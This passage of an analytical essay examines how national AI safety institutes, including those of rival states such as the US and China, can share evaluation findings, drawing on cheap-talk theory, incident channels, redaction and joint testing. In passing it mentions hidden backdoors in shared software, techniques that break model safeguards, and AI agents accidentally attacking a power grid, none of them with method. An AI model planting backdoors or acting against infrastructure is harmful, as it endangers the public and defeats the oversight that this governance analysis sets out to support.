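Institutes could keep common methods and still reduce the risk by putting an expiry date on each shared test and reserving part of their budget for a different approach to the same question. Duplicating every test would waste scarce staff time, so it makes sense to save independent tests for findings that governments might act on, such as a claim that a model can help make a weapon.

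### Why divergent interests make messages less informative

A sender may also want the receiver to react more or less strongly than it would if it knew the facts. An institute might play down a fault to protect its country's leading developer, or exaggerate one to defend its budget.

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a founding paper in the economics of communication, analyses this problem. A sender who knows the facts chooses a message, and a receiver then chooses an action that affects both. The message is what economists call "cheap talk", meaning that it is free to send and the receiver cannot check it.

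Suppose the severity of a danger is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants its response to match the severity. The sender, who wants to protect a company, wants the response to be 0.1 lower. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual response and the one it wants.

Exact reports do not work because, if the receiver believed every number, a sender that found a severity of 0.8 would report 0.7. The receiver would learn to adjust each report upward, the sender would understate further, and the numbers would become meaningless.

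Two broad messages can work, however. The sender calls a danger "serious" if its severity is above 0.7 and "not serious" if it is below. The receiver responds with the average of the range, 0.85 or 0.35. At a severity of exactly 0.7, the sender wants a response of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It does better by saying "serious" above 0.7 and "not serious" below, so it tells the truth, but only roughly.

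The number of useful messages falls as interests diverge. In this example, a gap of 0.02 between the preferred responses allows up to five distinct messages, a gap of 0.05 allows three, and a gap of 0.1 allows two. At a gap of 0.25 or more, nothing the sender says can inform the receiver. Crawford and Sobel also show that an uninformative outcome is always possible, because a receiver who expects nothing useful will ignore every message.

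This helps to explain why a short warning can be more credible than a detailed risk estimate. It is also a reason to send evidence that the receiver can check, such as a log, a reproducible test or a working demonstration. Institutes with different interests can still learn from such evidence, because the result concerns messages the receiver has to take on trust. A receiver that cannot check anything needs a sender with similar interests. Partners that deal with each other repeatedly also have reputations to protect, which the basic model leaves out.

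The assumption that senders are honest fails if, for example, an institute finds that its country's best model leaks foreign customers' data, and the developer is about to sign a large export contract. If the model is already on sale, a foreign partner can test it. If it isn't, the partner needs joint work in which it chooses some of the tasks and sees the raw results. A sender that wanted to hide the fault would probably refuse, so only formal integration with a right to inspect could guarantee access.

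### Institutes of rival states

How much the institutes of rival governments can tell each other depends on the topic, because the governments share some interests but not others. The United States and China would both suffer if terrorists used a model to make a biological weapon, but they compete over whose models are better at cyber-attacks. If either government assured the other that its new model was useless to hackers, the other would learn little, since a government might say this whether or not it was true.

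Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rivals cooperate on technical safety research. The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities generally, help the rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judge that researching verification and writing common protocols are less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

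Rivals could still cooperate on some evaluation work without revealing much, such as studying how to make tests more reliable or how often models produce false or biased content. Elicitation is more sensitive because a technique that brings out a hidden ability can also improve a product. For example, evaluators found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their systems. Protocols have risks too, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to promote their own interests.

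Chinese and American scientists already work together. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. In November 2026 Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. It used public information to assess how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of advanced AI, and called for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence. Its contributors included Alibaba, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and the French group SaferAI.

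The project succeeded partly because participants had to disclose little. It excluded military uses and does not represent any government's position. Such exchanges can build a common vocabulary and personal contacts, but a foreign institute cannot learn from them what an unreleased model can do.

Official contacts have also grown. China is not a member of the Network, but in September 2026 it agreed with the United States to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the United States calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither government defined an incident in its announcement or specified who would respond to a report.

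On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US-China dialogue to include best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This fits the kind of protocol work that Bucknall and colleagues consider less risky. Bessent also said that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

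President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the meeting. The restriction is compatible with an understanding on human control, but it shows how narrow the common interest is. The promise also has little credibility because it is unwritten and neither side can inspect the other's military systems.

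The incident channel faces the same problem. If one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's power grid, the first country's government would call to say that the attack was not deliberate. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either side could reassure the other in such a case.

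The caller would be more convincing if it sent information the other side could use or check, such as the internet addresses the agents were using, a way to block them and logs of what they had done. The receiver could then see whether the attacks stopped and whether the logs matched its own records. Technical staff from each country's institute could agree on the message format in advance without exchanging secrets.

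Rivals could also test the same open-weight model on their own computers and compare results, without giving either side access to the other's systems. Joint tests of unreleased models would be much riskier. Brookings researcher Kyle Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Light-touch communication may therefore be the most that rivals can manage for now, even where it is not enough.

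### Removing details and waiting

Removing details works well if the receiver can act on what remains. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries could photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Institutes could similarly agree in advance how much detail their reports would contain.

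Delaying disclosure works if its danger falls faster than the value of the evidence. For example, if a developer needs 30 days to repair a safeguard, an institute could wait until the repair is done before telling its partners how the attack worked. The partners would still learn something useful for testing other models.

Neither approach works if the sensitive detail is what the receiver needs now. For example, if a technique breaks the safeguards of several models already in public use, a partner may want to know whether its government's chatbot is vulnerable. A report without the technique would only worry the partner's staff, and a month's delay would leave the chatbot exposed.

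The institutes could share the technique under stricter rules, with a secure channel, few recipients and a ban on passing it on without consent. They could also do joint work without handing it over. The partner would give the sender access to a copy of its chatbot, the sender would run the attack, and together they would report which safeguards had failed.

### Whether integration is worth its cost

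Institutes may need a common body even if all the other premises hold, because informal exchange can become too slow or too large. Whether they should build one depends partly on how much they would use it.

In an invented example, a clearing house takes 20 staff-years to set up and 5 a year to run. If it saves its members 8 staff-years of work a year, the net gain is 3 a year, and they need almost seven years to recover the initial 20. That is a long time in a field where methods change quickly and the American institute has had three names in three years. If the members exchange enough evidence to save 25 staff-years a year, they recover the initial 20 in one year. This arithmetic helps to explain why financial intelligence units exchanged information for a decade before they set up a secretariat.

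The choice of structure affects more than staff time. Adan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a more formal structure could make members feel more responsible for the Network. But a permanent body would probably make lock-in worse, because its staff would have their own reasons to defend existing methods.

Waiting until the benefits are obvious can also be a mistake. Mengesha points out that nuclear safety and other fields built trust and common procedures over decades, often after accidents. AI may leave less time to learn from failures, and the first severe incident could do great harm. If ten institutes had to work out whom to alert during an attack that spread within hours, they would probably finish too late.

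This is a good argument for agreeing on emergency procedures early, but a weaker one for building a large organisation. The members could accept a binding duty to report certain dangers by a deadline and leave everything else voluntary. They could add a secretariat or clearing house if exchanges increased.

### Silence, free-riding and withdrawal

Critics of voluntary sharing can point out that little of it seems to happen. *AI Security Priorities* describes lessons about AI failures, attacks and responses as "currently learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all". The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 per cent of the countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Outsiders may also not know whether a voluntary system works. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement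 among AI developers in March 2025, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) found very few public details about how it operated.

Partners can learn from silence if they know that a test took place, which is the best reply to the objection about silence. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and an institute tests half of each kind without error but publishes only reassuring results. If nobody else knows which models it tested, it is silent about all 10 dangerous models and the 45 harmless ones it did not test, so a model without a published result has an 18 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the institute publishes a list of its tests, silence about a model on the list shows that the model is dangerous, and the institute gains little by hiding the result.

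A shared list of tests would need no treaty, but developers and governments sometimes keep tests secret. An institute may also stay silent because a contract requires it, and partners could mistake that silence for a sign of bad news. For severe dangers, institutes need a duty to warn their partners and the developer's advance consent to do so.

Free-riding is less harmful when one institute would do the work anyway. If a test costs 10 units and is worth 12 to Britain, UK AISI will run it whether or not others contribute. It can then share the result with nine partners at little extra cost, and they do not use up the evidence by reading it.

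The reply doesn't cover tests that no single country would pay for. Suppose a test in Kiswahili also costs 10, and is worth 4 to Kenya and 1 to each of the other nine members. It is worth 13 to the group, but no institute would run it alone, so the members would need joint work with a pooled fund. Mengesha finds the same pattern in preparation for AI emergencies. The large institutes may also grow tired of paying for everyone else, even if sharing costs them little.

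The third objection is that a partner can stop sharing overnight. The other institutes would still have the evidence they had already received, and their own staff and tests, so this would do less damage than a sudden withdrawal from a joint laboratory. Formal agreements do not completely solve the problem either, because governments can leave treaties or ignore them.

This answer is much less reassuring for an institute that has stopped testing a risk because it relies on a partner to test it. Even UK AISI was vulnerable when American developers restricted its access in 2026. Institutes that depend on others should therefore keep a small team of their own in each important area and, where they can, a second source of evidence.

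To make promises more costly to break, Mengesha suggests that organisations filing emergency plans in the proposed registry could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. A company might accept a bond in return for lighter regulation or access to public computing power. A national institute probably could not, because its own government might order it to break the promise. More generally, Mengesha argues that institutions without enforcement powers should be judged by whether they improve on the present situation, even if they guarantee nothing. That standard is fair for ordinary findings but too low for a warning on which lives depend.

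### Matching conditions to a form and a design

More than one condition in the table can apply to the same finding. For example, an institute might share a short warning immediately and arrange a joint test to check the details.

| Condition | Form of cooperation | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver can act alone and check the evidence, and disclosure is safe | Information sharing | Light-touch: a non-binding memorandum, named contacts and a voluntary reporting template |
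| The receiver cannot tell what a result means | Coordination | Common definitions and reporting format, with separate tests |
| A response works only if several countries adopt it | Coordination | An agreed standard, made binding if countries could gain by ignoring it |
| A government may act on one uncertain result | Information sharing, after coordination on the question | Separate tests by different methods; institutes record results before exchanging them |
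| The receiver cannot check a result from outside, or the sender has reason to distort it | Joint work | Staff from both institutes choose tasks and see raw results; a formal right to inspect if the sender might refuse |
| The receiver urgently needs dangerous details | Information sharing or joint work | A small group with a secure channel and limits on further use, or a test that keeps the technique with the sender |
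| A severe danger requires a warning within hours | Information sharing | A binding duty and deadline, with the developer's consent in advance |
| A test benefits many members, but none would pay for it alone | Joint work | A pooled fund, with a share of control for the institutes whose languages or risks it covers |
| Many members exchange large amounts of evidence | Information sharing | A secretariat or clearing house, once the savings justify the cost |
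| The institutes belong to rival states | Information sharing, with limited coordination on protocols | Public research, separate tests of open-weight models and an incident channel for evidence the other side can check |
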